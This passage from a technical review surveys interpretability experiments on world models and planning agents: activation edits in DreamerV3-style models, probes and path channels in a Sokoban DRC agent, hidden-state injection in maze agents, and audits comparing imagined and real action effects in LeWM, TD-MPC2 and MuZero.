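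This test identifies which component carries an effect, but not which variable inside it does. DreamerV3's $h$ contains thousands of numbers, and replacing all of them removes every difference the edit made in $h$.

### Training an editor on later frames

The usual LoReFT editor learns to improve the edited frame, but the test then asks how good the later frames are. An appendix to *RolloutFaith* gives a simple approximation that shows why these goals can conflict. Let $\delta$ be a small edit and $J_k$ the Jacobian of the model's update at step $k$. If $g_h$ is the gradient of the score at step $h$, meaning how the score responds to small changes in the state, then

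$$\text{gain at step } h \approx g_h^{\top} J_{h-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, \delta$$

The effect at the edited step involves no Jacobians, so the best small edit for that step follows $g_0$. For later steps, the best edit also depends on how the dynamics change it. If the score depends only on $u$ in the earlier system, where $u' = 0.5u + w$ and $w' = 0.5w$, adding 1 to $u$ raises the score by 1 immediately and by an average of 0.12 over the next eight steps. Adding 1 to $w$ doesn't change the score immediately, but raises it by an average of 0.49 over those eight steps. An editor trained only on the edited frame would edit $u$.

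Yao and colleagues therefore trained a second version of LoReFT on the four frames after the edit, leaving the edited frame out of the objective. The new version beat the original in three of nine combinations at the edited step, five over the next eight steps, and six over steps 17 to 24. This is the hoped-for pattern, but the counts are weak evidence, because if the two versions were equally good, the new one would still win at least six of nine about a quarter of the time. Two of the six later wins were also for STORM. On Crafter, the new version only did less harm than the original (−1.63 points compared with −1.88), and on CoinRun its gain was zero.

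On Cartpole, the clearest improvement was for DIAMOND, whose sustained gain rose by 2.92 points (1.64 to 4.19), from 0.32 to 3.24. DreamerV3 improved by only 0.24 points (0.08 to 0.41). On CoinRun, the new version made DIAMOND's edited frame 8.67 points worse (7.79 to 9.55) and caused a sustained loss of 1.06 points for STORM (0.51 to 1.70).

The best result had the same weakness as LoReFT's earlier success. The new editor's sustained gain on Cartpole was still 3.24 when the target was DIAMOND's own predicted frame. Training on later frames had made the correction to the model last longer, but had not produced a way to set a chosen variable.

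## Interventions on recurrent agents that plan without explicit rollouts

The edits described so far changed a world model's predictions. Some recurrent agents have no built-in world model, but their hidden state still represents what they will do many moves ahead. Researchers can directly test whether a predicted future causes an action by editing that representation and observing the agent's behaviour.

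### A Sokoban agent and its internal steps

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares, some of them walls. The agent is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a stack of three convolutional LSTM layers. Each layer holds two vectors of 32 numbers, $h$ and $c$, for every square, and updates each square from its immediate neighbours using the same weights everywhere.

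For every move, the agent runs the whole stack three times on the same observation. Each run is a tick, and the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next one. Training uses only the game's rewards, with no objective for predicting observations. If $s_{t,n}$ is the agent's whole recurrent state after $n$ ticks of move $t$, and $o_t$ is the observation, then

$$s_{t,n+1} = F(s_{t,n}, o_t), \quad n = 0, 1, 2, \qquad s_{t+1,0} = s_{t,3}$$

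A tick only gives the agent more computation about its present position, unlike a step of an imagined rollout. Any information the state contains about the next 50 moves is present at the same time, spread over the grid. Researchers can also add computation without a move by showing the agent the same observation again and discarding its action, which they call a thinking step.

The high-level account has two variables for each square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction of the agent's next movement there. Either variable is "never" if the event does not happen. Both depend on what the agent later does, so researchers can label the squares only after the episode ends.

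These variables record only the next event at each square. Suppose the agent will push one box to the right across a square and later push another box down across it. The first variable is "right" until the first push and "down" afterwards, and the arrows on other squares don't always determine that it becomes "down". The two variables may therefore not be closed where routes cross, however accurately a probe reads them.

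### A plan that drives moves and improves with computation

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear probe for each variable. Each probe read the 192 numbers that the network's three layers hold for a square, and used the same weights for every square and move. The F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, was 86 per cent for box pushes and 72 per cent for the agent's movements. The box probe identified at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 moves before they happened.

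To test whether the agent used this information, Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change to the state that raised the probe's reading for a chosen direction to a set level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ stands for the activity the probe reads, and $p$ for the probe's weights for that direction. The edit also set the readings for the other directions to zero. Across 24,000 tests on hard levels, the agent acted in line with the edit 49 per cent of the time for box pushes and 7 per cent for its own movements. The second probe was fairly accurate, so this is another case where a readable variable was hard to control.

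The agent sometimes ignored edits that would have made it push a box into an obvious dead end. To allow for this, Taufeeque and colleagues also tried all three alternative directions at each point and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate for box pushes rose to 82.5 per cent. But three independent attempts, each with a 49.3 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one success 87 per cent of the time, so the increase is not evidence that dead ends caused the failures.

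Extra computation improved the plan. Six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 per cent, and the box probe's F1 score rose during those steps. The rising score is ambiguous by itself because the probe wasn't trained on the first five moves of each episode. A low early score could mean that the plan was poor, or that the network represented it in a form the probe couldn't yet decode. The agent's behaviour supports the first explanation. Without thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early in levels that it solved only with them.

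The agent also gave itself thinking time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every move carries a 0.1-point penalty. Most of these cycles began within the first five moves, and giving the agent six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of the early ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60 per cent of levels. The plan's F1 score also rose faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per move compared with 0.60 at matching moments in other episodes. This is weaker evidence, because plans scored 51 per cent at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 per cent elsewhere, and so had more room to improve.

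Once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped using edits to enforce a poor plan, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it. In one nearly empty level, they dictated the first four moves of a box, and on the fifth the agent switched to a shorter route. But in a level with two equally good paths, an edit at the first step determined which one the agent took. They suggest that edits failed because each one changed only the square where the box or agent was at the time, so the rest of the grid still held the old plan.

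A probe can also decode a plan from a network that doesn't carry it from move to move. The same study trained a ResNet, a convolutional network with no recurrent state, and a probe on its layers decoded the plan with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent. The plan became more accurate from the early to the middle layers but not over successive moves, because the network computed it afresh each time.

### Redirecting the plan square by square

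Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* and used smaller probes. Each probe had 160 weights and took as input only the 32 numbers of $c$ for one square in one layer. Probes on the raw observation did far worse. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input hardly helped, so the network seems to store information about what will happen at a square at that square's own position in the grid.

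They fitted these probes separately for each layer, using the last tick of each move, then applied them to all 15 ticks of five thinking steps. The scores rose in every layer. This partially tests a shared alignment map, since the probes worked at ticks that weren't used to fit them. However, a low score at an early tick again has two possible explanations.

Levels with corridors provide evidence that doesn't depend on probes. A box stands next to a target at the corridor's entrance, and pushing it straight onto the target blocks the way to another box at the far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to reach that rate at length 10 and three at length 14. In the decoded examples, the planned route grew backwards from the far end, and the agent changed its first push once the route reached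 the entrance.

Bush and colleagues then tried to make the agent take the longer of two routes. In one set of 200 levels the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and in another it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the state at each square of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long route. A test succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates (%), averaged over five sets of vectors.

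| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well at redirecting the agent's path, but their results varied widely. In layer 3, their success rate averaged 27.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Since there were only five sets and rates can't be negative, at least one set must have redirected the agent in roughly 70 per cent of levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short path can make the agent avoid it. The layer 3 result for boxes is much better evidence that the direction of the edit matters, because random vectors almost never worked there.

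Bush and colleagues added the "never" vectors at every move, and the direction vector at every move until the agent had stepped onto the square or pushed the box off it. The success rates therefore show that the plan controls behaviour, but not how long the agent would have kept an altered plan without repeated edits. The edits did spread across the grid in the examples they decoded after four moves, where the agent's plan followed the long route well beyond the one square where they had inserted a direction.

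Their tests with changing walls better show how persistent a plan is. In the examples they show, the agent found another route when a new wall blocked the planned one. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in some levels but kept its old plan in others. An agent that planned afresh from every observation would have no reason to keep the old route, so some of the plan must persist in the recurrent state even when the current observation favours a different one.

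### Channels that store paths and weights that extend them

The probes combine many numbers, so they don't show which parts of the network hold the plan or how the network builds it. In June 2025, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues published *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which addressed both questions for the DRC from the 2024 study. They inspected all 96 channels of $h$ and classified 59 as path channels. A channel is one of the 32 numbers in a layer, viewed across the whole grid. Typically, high activity at a square in a path channel means that a particular move will happen there, such as a box going right or the agent going up.

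To check this classification, they erased what a channel had carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute it from the current observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't due only to the number of channels.

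They also edited the channels to change the agent's next action. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with a best-case rate of 82.5 per cent with the earlier probes. Edits to the agent channels succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent. The improvement is clear for the agent's movements, but the margins of error for box pushes overlap. The highest score, 99.7 per cent, came from editing four channels that pass the next action to the output. That result is weak evidence of planning, because an edit so close to the output would also work in an agent that doesn't plan.

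More importantly, the weights between path channels extend routes both forwards and backwards. If the "box right" channel is active at one square, one set of weights activates it at the next square to the right, continuing the route forwards. Another set activates it at the square to the left, extending a route backwards from a target. Weaker connections to the other channels let a route turn. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along a route and erases it. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

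This is close to the rule $G$ of a high-level model. Taufeeque and colleagues read it from the weights instead of fitting it to recorded runs, and the same weights act at every tick. They also tested parts of it by intervention. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between "down" and "right" left both routes active. In another level, they made the negative activity at a wall positive, and the planned route then went through the wall, as expected from the proposed explanation.

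A larger version of the wall test used cases from 512 levels where the plan at a square had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Reversing the sign of the negative activity prevented the weakening in 85 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 49 per cent for short-term ones. The rate may be lower for short-term channels because their negative activity also has other causes, such as competition between directions.

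The difference between short-term and long-term channels also affects whether one alignment map works for every move. Short-term channels hold events up to about 10 moves ahead, and long-term channels hold those from about 10 to 50. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, the short-term "right" channel holds the first push and a long-term "down" channel holds the second. After the first push, "right" stops suppressing the short-term "down" channel, and the second push appears there too. The network therefore stores the information that a variable for the next push alone leaves out. A map that reads both kinds of channel can stay fixed across moves, but one that follows a particular push has to read different channels at different times.

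Some channels change their meaning completely between ticks. One channel in the top layer helps to mark the agent's position at the first tick of a move. By the third tick, it is active across the whole grid if the next action is "left". A probe fitted to the last tick would decode this channel incorrectly at the first tick.

The agent normally overwrites parts of its plan to keep it up to date. When a new observation shows that the agent or a box has moved, the input weights send activity of the opposite sign to the path channels and delete the move just made. An edit that adds a push at one square can therefore last only until a box has made that push, and competition from a stronger route may remove it earlier.

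An edit to the plan as a whole can last longer. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the agent with both routes already written into its hidden state, each two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, it chose the shorter. This one-shot edit had a lasting effect, although they tried it in only one level. The result also shows that the agent normally prefers short routes because they connect first, not because the network compares their lengths.

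On larger boards, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let it extend further, and the agent could solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide instead of 15. A larger factor could leave the plan stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere changed chaotically.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they still can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its route.

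### Recurrent policies that settle into loops

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied persistence in a wider range of agents. Some moved through 10-by-10 mazes while seeing only the 3-by-3 area around them, and others played Procgen games, whose levels are computer-generated. Each agent played the same level several times in a row. It returned to the start after each episode but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned about the level.

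To measure whether nearby trajectories converge, Li and colleagues ran each agent twice, with a tiny disturbance in one run. Let $\delta_k$ be the distance between the two runs $k$ steps later, counting both the hidden state and the state of the environment. Their measure is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \log\frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\delta_k} = \frac{1}{K-1}\log\frac{\delta_K}{\delta_0}$$

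with $K = 1{,}000$. A negative value means that the runs ended up closer together than they began, and a positive value that they moved apart. A value of $-0.01$, for example, would mean that the difference had shrunk to about 0.00005 of its original size. As the second expression shows, all the distances in between cancel out. The difference could grow for several hundred steps and still give a negative result, so $\lambda$ can't show whether an edit has an effect over a 15-step horizon.

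$\lambda$ was mostly negative in trained agents and positive in untrained ones across the tested combinations of task, network and training method. Once an agent had learned a level, it repeated the same route in every episode and its hidden state traced a closed loop. After a random disturbance to the hidden state, most agents soon returned to their loop. Recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, where the player must constantly react to moving enemies or fish.

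Repeated episodes encourage these loops, because an agent that follows the same route receives the same observations in the same order. To find out how much the network itself contributes, Li and colleagues started a trained network from 100,000 random states and repeatedly fed it one recorded sequence of observations. The network settled into many different loops, whereas a network that contracted everywhere would have ended in the same loop every time. Only some of these loops produced actions matching those that had generated the recorded observations.

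A network can erase small disturbances and still remember things because its state returns to the same loop after a small edit, but a large enough edit can move the state to a different loop, where it may stay.

### Injecting an adapted hidden state

Li and colleagues tested such a large edit in the maze agents. An agent with an empty memory typically needed about 250 steps to explore a maze and settle on a route. When they started the agent's episode with the hidden state of an agent that had already settled, the typical time fell to about 50 steps.

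They then asked which part of the state was responsible. They had used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in the hidden state that correlated most strongly with the shape of the agent's route. Now they repeated the injection, replacing either these directions or all the others with noise.

| Hidden state at the start | Typical steps to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty | 250 |
| Copied from an adapted agent | 50 |
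| Copied, with only the route directions kept | 50 |
| Copied, with only the route directions randomised | 250 |

The last two rows are a good control, because both states are partly noise but only one helps. The figures are the peaks of histograms, so they don't show how often an injection failed. None of the four conditions uses a state from an agent adapted to a different maze, which would distinguish knowledge of this maze from a general readiness to stop exploring.

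The injection is a one-time edit, but its benefit lasts for the whole route. The environment helps maintain this benefit, because an agent that starts on the right route sees what an adapted agent would see, and those observations keep its hidden state on the same loop. The route directions come from the average hidden state over each loop, so they describe which route the agent is following but not necessarily where it is on that route. The experiment therefore supports a high-level variable for the whole route, but doesn't test a rule for updating that variable from step to step.

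### What carries over to explicit rollouts

The Sokoban agent's predicted future causally influences its actions, as a rollout does in a decision-time planner such as MuZero. The interventions show that researchers can find a representation of events dozens of moves ahead, change it, and get the corresponding behaviour. They also suggest that an edit to a plan should change enough of the plan to keep it consistent. These findings do not depend on whether the designers built in a world model.

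The evidence about timing doesn't carry over as easily. Following the arrows shows the order of the plan, but the variables that researchers tested don't assign a step number to each event. Researchers can test whether the agent plans to push a box down from a particular location, but they would need another variable to test whether it expects to do so in 12 moves. The plan also has no predicted state for each future step, so the formulas for how errors grow along a rollout don't apply. A later tick can correct an earlier tick's mistake anywhere in the plan, whereas an ordinary rollout never revises its earlier states.

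It is also hard to compare how long edits last in these agents and in free-running rollouts. These agents receive a real observation at every step, and the Sokoban agent receives it at every tick. The observation can contradict an edit, as when the agent sees a shorter route, or sustain it, as in the mazes. A free-running rollout has no observations to do either, so the fading of Sokoban edits and the lasting effect of an injected maze state are equally weak evidence of how long edits to a world model would last.

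The probe scores measure how well a plan predicts the agent's own moves, not how well the agent understands its environment. If the agent makes a level unsolvable and then carries out a futile plan exactly, the probe can still score 100 per cent. Finding world-model errors requires comparing the plan with the rules of the game, for example by checking whether a route passes through a wall.

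## Comparing imagined effects with real ones

The tests used for explanations can also compare a world model with its environment. They treat the environment as the detailed system and the world model as the account of it. The encoder serves as the alignment map, because it turns real observations into the model's latent state, and the learned dynamics serve as the high-level rule.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, state the condition that such an account has to meet. If $z_t$ is the encoding of the real observations up to step $t$ and $\hat f$ is the learned dynamics, then

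$$\hat f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$$

This is the same one-step condition, so a model that meets it everywhere predicts the correct latent state at every horizon. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also require that two different physical states never share an encoding. This requirement, which causal abstraction lacks, rules out a model that encodes every observation as the same vector.

A planner compares actions, so the accuracy of the differences between predictions matters most. Suppose a car will end at a speed of 5.0 if it brakes lightly and 5.1 if it coasts. One model predicts 5.3 and 5.4, and another predicts 5.1 and 5.0. The second model's errors are only a third as large, but it wrongly predicts that the car will end up faster if it brakes than if it coasts. In general, if $e_a$ and $e_b$ are a model's errors under actions $a$ and $b$, its error about the effect of choosing $a$ over $b$ is $e_a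 - e_b$. Errors common to both actions cancel, and errors with opposite signs add in magnitude.

### Three gates

Vakalis, whose error inequality separates misreading the starting state from mispredicting what follows, built a test of imagined effects around that separation. The tester chooses a quantity, a horizon and a set of action sequences before looking at any model. The simulator and the model then start from the same real states, and the model has to pass three gates in order:

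1. Can a probe read the quantity now? A linear probe fitted to encodings of real states has to recover the quantity on held-out states.
2. Can the probe read the real effect of an action? The tester runs the actions in the simulator, encodes the real endpoints and checks whether the probe's readings change as the quantity does.
3. Does the imagined effect match the real one? The model runs the same actions without observations, and the probe reads its imagined endpoints.

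The second gate is necessary because a probe can be accurate enough to measure states but too coarse to measure effects. If speeds range from 0 to 10, a typical error of 0.5 hardly matters for measuring the speed itself, but it can hide the effect of an action that changes the speed by 0.1. When a model fails either of the first two gates, Vakalis draws no conclusion about its imagined effects.

The third gate compares the model with two alternatives. One predicts that the actions make no difference. The other, the oracle, applies the probe to an encoding of the real endpoint. The oracle uses the same encoder and probe as the model, so any advantage it has comes from errors in the imagined transitions.

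### Rotation with excess gain

The main experiment used Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and LeWorldModel (LeWM), which learns from video and actions to predict the encoding of the next frame. LeWM has no decoder and receives no rewards. The experiment examined the speed of the runner's torso after five steps. Each of the 96 test groups had three starting states and six ways of changing the motor commands.

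The table gives $R^2$ for each gate. In the last two columns, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no effect.

| | Quantity now | Real effect | Imagined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three LeWM networks | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, five PreJEPA networks | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, three LeWM networks | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29, 0.37 |

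All three LeWM networks on Cheetah passed the first two gates, yet their imagined effects were far less accurate than predicting no effect. The networks did respond to the actions, and over the whole latent state the imagined change pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the change that the speed probe reads was nearly orthogonal to the real change in speed, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Vakalis calls this pattern rotation with excess gain.

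An example with a two-number latent state shows how both can be true. Suppose the second number is the speed, and two actions really change the state by $(3, 1)$ and $(3, 0)$, while the model imagines $(3, 0)$ and $(3, 2)$. Taken together, the imagined and real changes have a cosine similarity of 0.88, so a tester who compared only whole latent states would see little wrong. But the real changes in speed are 1 and 0, and the imagined ones are 0 and 2, so the model attributes the acceleration to the wrong action and doubles it.

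The same picture accounts for the size of the scores. If the imagined effects are $g$ times as large as the real ones and the cosine between them is $\cos\theta$, then, measured against predicting no effect,

$$R^2 = 2g\cos\theta - g^2$$

With a cosine of zero and $g$ between 1.7 and 2.6, this gives −2.9 to −6.8, which covers the observed range. A model can therefore raise its score to zero just by shrinking its imagined effects. The effects imagined by PreJEPA, which predicts the outputs of a fixed, pretrained image encoder, were too small instead of too large, so a score near zero is not evidence that it modeled the actions' effects correctly.

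Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger spins a hinged object, is a better test because the probe could read the real effects well. One of the three networks did worse than predicting no effect, while the other two captured some of the effect. The three networks differed only in their random seeds, so the severe failure isn't a fixed property of LeWM. In all eleven networks across the three experiments, the imagined endpoints were less accurate than the oracle's. Some deficit is almost inevitable, because the oracle receives frames from the real endpoint, and the starting frames may not fully determine the future.

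The Cheetah result is weak at the second gate, where an $R^2$ of 0.13 to 0.20 means that the probe captured only a small part of the effect even with the real endpoint. When Vakalis later tested LeWM, PreJEPA and TD-MPC2 on the same starting states and actions, LeWM failed the second gate on states from a trained policy. I would therefore trust the Cheetah result as proof that such a failure can happen, but not as an estimate of how common it is.

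### Readouts that fail before the third gate

The audit of DreamerV3 ended at the first gate. Vakalis tried six ways of reading the current quantity from the model's state in each of four checkpoints. Only the posterior logits, the unnormalised log-probabilities from which the network computes its distribution over codes, passed in all four. The probabilities passed in two. The sampled codes, the most likely codes, the recurrent state $h$, and $h$ together with the sample failed in all four.

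This matters for rollouts because the model passes a sample, not the distribution, to its next step. In a second experiment, even 1,024 samples did not reproduce the result from the exact logits. One reason may be that a logit can vary with the state even when its code is too improbable to appear in 1,024 draws. $h$ could still contain the information despite failing this gate. The replacement tests in *RolloutFaith* showed that $h$ carries much of an edit's effect to later steps, and a non-linear probe might have read more from it. Vakalis did not test DreamerV3's imagined effects.

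A separate audit of three TD-MPC2 networks also stopped early in all 24 combinations of network, training stage, states and action size. On states from a trained policy, probes on the fully trained networks could decode the speed but not the real effects of the actions. On states from random behaviour, the probes couldn't decode the speed.

### Latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure violations of their condition without a probe. The model encodes the start of a recorded episode, then runs for $H$ steps on the recorded actions alone. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) compares the result, $\hat z_H$, with the encoding of the real observations at that step:

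$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

A perfect model scores 100 per cent at every horizon, and predicting the average latent state scores 0. A model could score well by encoding only what is easy to predict, so probes fitted to the encodings test whether they still contain the physical state. A second check decoded the imagined states and compared them with the simulator's. Across models and tasks, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.81.

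They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple control tasks, with four random seeds each. One version of each model received the simulator's state, including velocities, and another received images. In a third version, on CartPole, the encoder received images and the true velocities, but the model predicted without them during the rollout. The table gives LRC after 10 steps of CartPole, in per cent.

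| | From states | From pixels | From pixels and true velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 29.6 | 80.8 |
| LeWM | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Probes recovered positions well in most cases and velocities less well, especially in the models trained on pixels. Supplying the velocities helped TD-MPC2 a great deal, but DreamerV3 got worse, perhaps because the velocities reached its posterior and not the prior that generates its rollouts.

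Rollouts can deteriorate even when no information is missing. In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the CartPole state through up to three layers of an invertible non-linear function, which preserves all the information, before giving it to the models. LeWM's rollouts got worse as the number of layers grew, and its planner solved the task only with one layer or none.

These tests used recorded random actions, which may have taken the agents to unfamiliar states. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated them on each agent's own behaviour, LRC was the same or lower in every case except LeWM from pixels on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must touch a target.

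### High reward with inaccurate rollouts

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from pixels even where their rollouts were poor. LeWM's 10-step rollouts from pixels on CartPole were excellent, but its planner earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 from states. Swinging the pole upright takes many more than 10 steps, and LeWM has no value function to evaluate a plan that ends before then.

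To find out what the value function contributes, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy heads and planned with its dynamics alone. A probe decoded each imagined state, and the planner chose the actions that brought the decoded state closest to a goal, such as an upright pole. The normal controller looks only three steps ahead, but the planner without these heads had to look 20 to 50 steps ahead to swing the pole up. At those horizons, the version trained on states matched the normal controller's reward of about 900, while the version trained on pixels levelled off at about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, both versions needed to look only one step ahead.

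The heads had therefore compensated for dynamics that failed over long horizons. The size of the drop is less certain, because the replacement planner also depended on a probe, which may incorrectly decode imagined states that differ from the encodings it was fitted on.

These results suggest several reasons why a successful agent can have poor rollouts. DreamerV3 acts without rollouts, and TD-MPC2 encodes a new observation before each action, so its rollout errors don't carry over from one decision to the next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also planned on CartPole with the true simulator and added noise only to the encoder, and LRC collapsed while the reward could stay high.

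A value function can also guide an agent without specifying where its actions lead. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a reward only at the exit. The value of a square depends on its distance from the exit, so a correct value for a move doesn't reveal which of two equally distant squares it leads to. A world model that confused those squares would produce incorrect rollouts through them, but an agent that checked its real position after each move could still take a shortest path.

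Training for many goals removes much of this freedom. Letcher and colleagues prove that the value functions for a rich enough set of goals determine the environment's dynamics. They also recovered accurate dynamics for Reacher from an agent trained on four goals. An agent's value function may therefore contain information about the environment that its explicit rollouts lack.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran Dreamer-style models for 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar states. Rollouts from unfamiliar states tended to drift towards regions of the latent space that were common in training, even when the real system did something else. When those regions had high rewards, the model overestimated the reward. This contraction can make a rollout look stable even as it converges on the wrong future.

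The drift also made a common warning signal less reliable, because disagreement among separately trained predictors fell as the rollout reached familiar regions. Vakalis found a related limit in PreJEPA, where the five networks' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their error on states from a trained policy, but only 0.03 on states from random behaviour.

### What MuZero's model learned

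MuZero's training does not require its hidden states to match real ones. The hope was that it would learn a value-equivalent model, which predicts the correct return for any policy even if people can't interpret its states. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. The predicted returns were accurate over one or two steps, but the error grew with the horizon, even for the agent's own policy and within the number of steps used in training. The error was larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

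This makes it hard to discover a better policy by searching the model. When He and colleagues removed the learned policy's guidance from the search, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guidance, planning did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The policy saves search time and keeps the search near actions whose consequences the model predicts well.

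In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with a decoder to see what the hidden states represented. In 9-by-9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded positions followed the real game well even over long rollouts. In three Atari games, the decoded frames stayed close to the real ones for five steps, the number used in training, and then deteriorated. Small moving objects such as a ball were often blurred or missing.

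Guei and colleagues also found that tree search can tolerate such errors because it averages the values of many imagined states. In Go, the model overestimated some values and underestimated others, so the average was more accurate than the values of individual deep states. In Pong, the errors didn't cancel, but they stayed within limits. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, search could no longer tolerate the errors once it used thousands of simulations per move, and performance fell.

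### Where the measures disagree

The evidence that reward is uninformative is strongest when comparing tasks. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider examined the largest released TD-MPC2 model, which has 317 million parameters and was trained on 30 tasks. Reward and LRC at 30 steps had a rank correlation of −0.11, and on several tasks the model had nearly perfect reward but an LRC close to zero.

Vakalis compared five released sizes of TD-MPC2, including this one, on a single task, making Cheetah run. Vakalis used a simpler measure than the three-gate audit, decoding several physical quantities from the imagined endpoint with probes and computing their error relative to the real endpoint. Return fell as this transition error grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90, while the error in predicted reward stayed between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model had the worst transition error and its return collapsed,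 although its reward predictions were among the best.

The two findings are compatible. Some tasks need accurate rollouts more than others, so better dynamics can help within each task even if no relation appears across tasks. Vakalis's correlation is limited evidence, since five models would line up this well in the expected direction by chance about 4 per cent of the time, and these five came from one training recipe. Both studies indicate that accurate reward predictions or high rewards don't guarantee accurate transitions.

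The results for LeWM conflict more sharply. It had the best LRC on CartPole, and on Vakalis's simpler measure its transition error on Cheetah was 0.38, compared with 0.84 for TD-MPC2. Yet its imagined effects failed badly in the three-gate audit on the same task. The two favourable scores compare whole outcomes, which vary mainly because the episodes start differently and take different courses. The audit removes that variation and measures only what the chosen action changed. If one action accounts for 1 per cent of the variation among endpoints, a model can explain 97 per cent of the variation and still have a squared error three times as large as the squared effect.

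For DreamerV3, the difference comes from how the state was probed. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a non-linear probe on $h$ together with the probabilities of the codes, and recovered CartPole velocities from the pixel model with about a tenth of the error of a control trained on shuffled labels. Vakalis used a linear probe, and in most of the cases where it failed, it read $h$ or particular codes. A claim about whether DreamerV3 represents velocity has to include which part of the state the probe reads and how flexible the probe is.

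### Training on paired actions

If ordinary training constrains the effects of actions poorly, one remedy is to train on those effects directly. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save the simulator's full state and run it twice with the same noise, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Ordinary training on the two outcomes penalises $\|e_a\|^2 + \|e_b\|^2$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the prediction errors. Do-JEPA adds a penalty on $\|e_a - e_b\|^2$, the error in the predicted difference between the outcomes.

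The control models trained on the same pairs as separate examples, so any advantage comes from the comparison, not from extra data. On Push-T, a block-pushing task, the added penalty lowered LeWM's error in predicting the effects of actions by 28.4 per cent, measured in each model's own latent space. When Resani and Shi translated the effects into movements of the block, predictions improved by only 7 per cent for actions that moved it, and got about 3 per cent worse for actions drawn without selecting for a visible effect. Training on natural action sequences instead improved predictions by 13.5 per cent on new sequences of that kind, so a model seems to learn the effects of the kinds of actions it trains on.

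The penalty sometimes made ordinary predictions worse. In a robot-pushing environment, models trained from scratch with it had about 20 per cent less error in predicting effects when the physics changed, but over 50 per cent more error in their ordinary predictions. Fine-tuning an already trained model with the penalty kept ordinary predictions about as accurate and still lowered the error in predicting effects.

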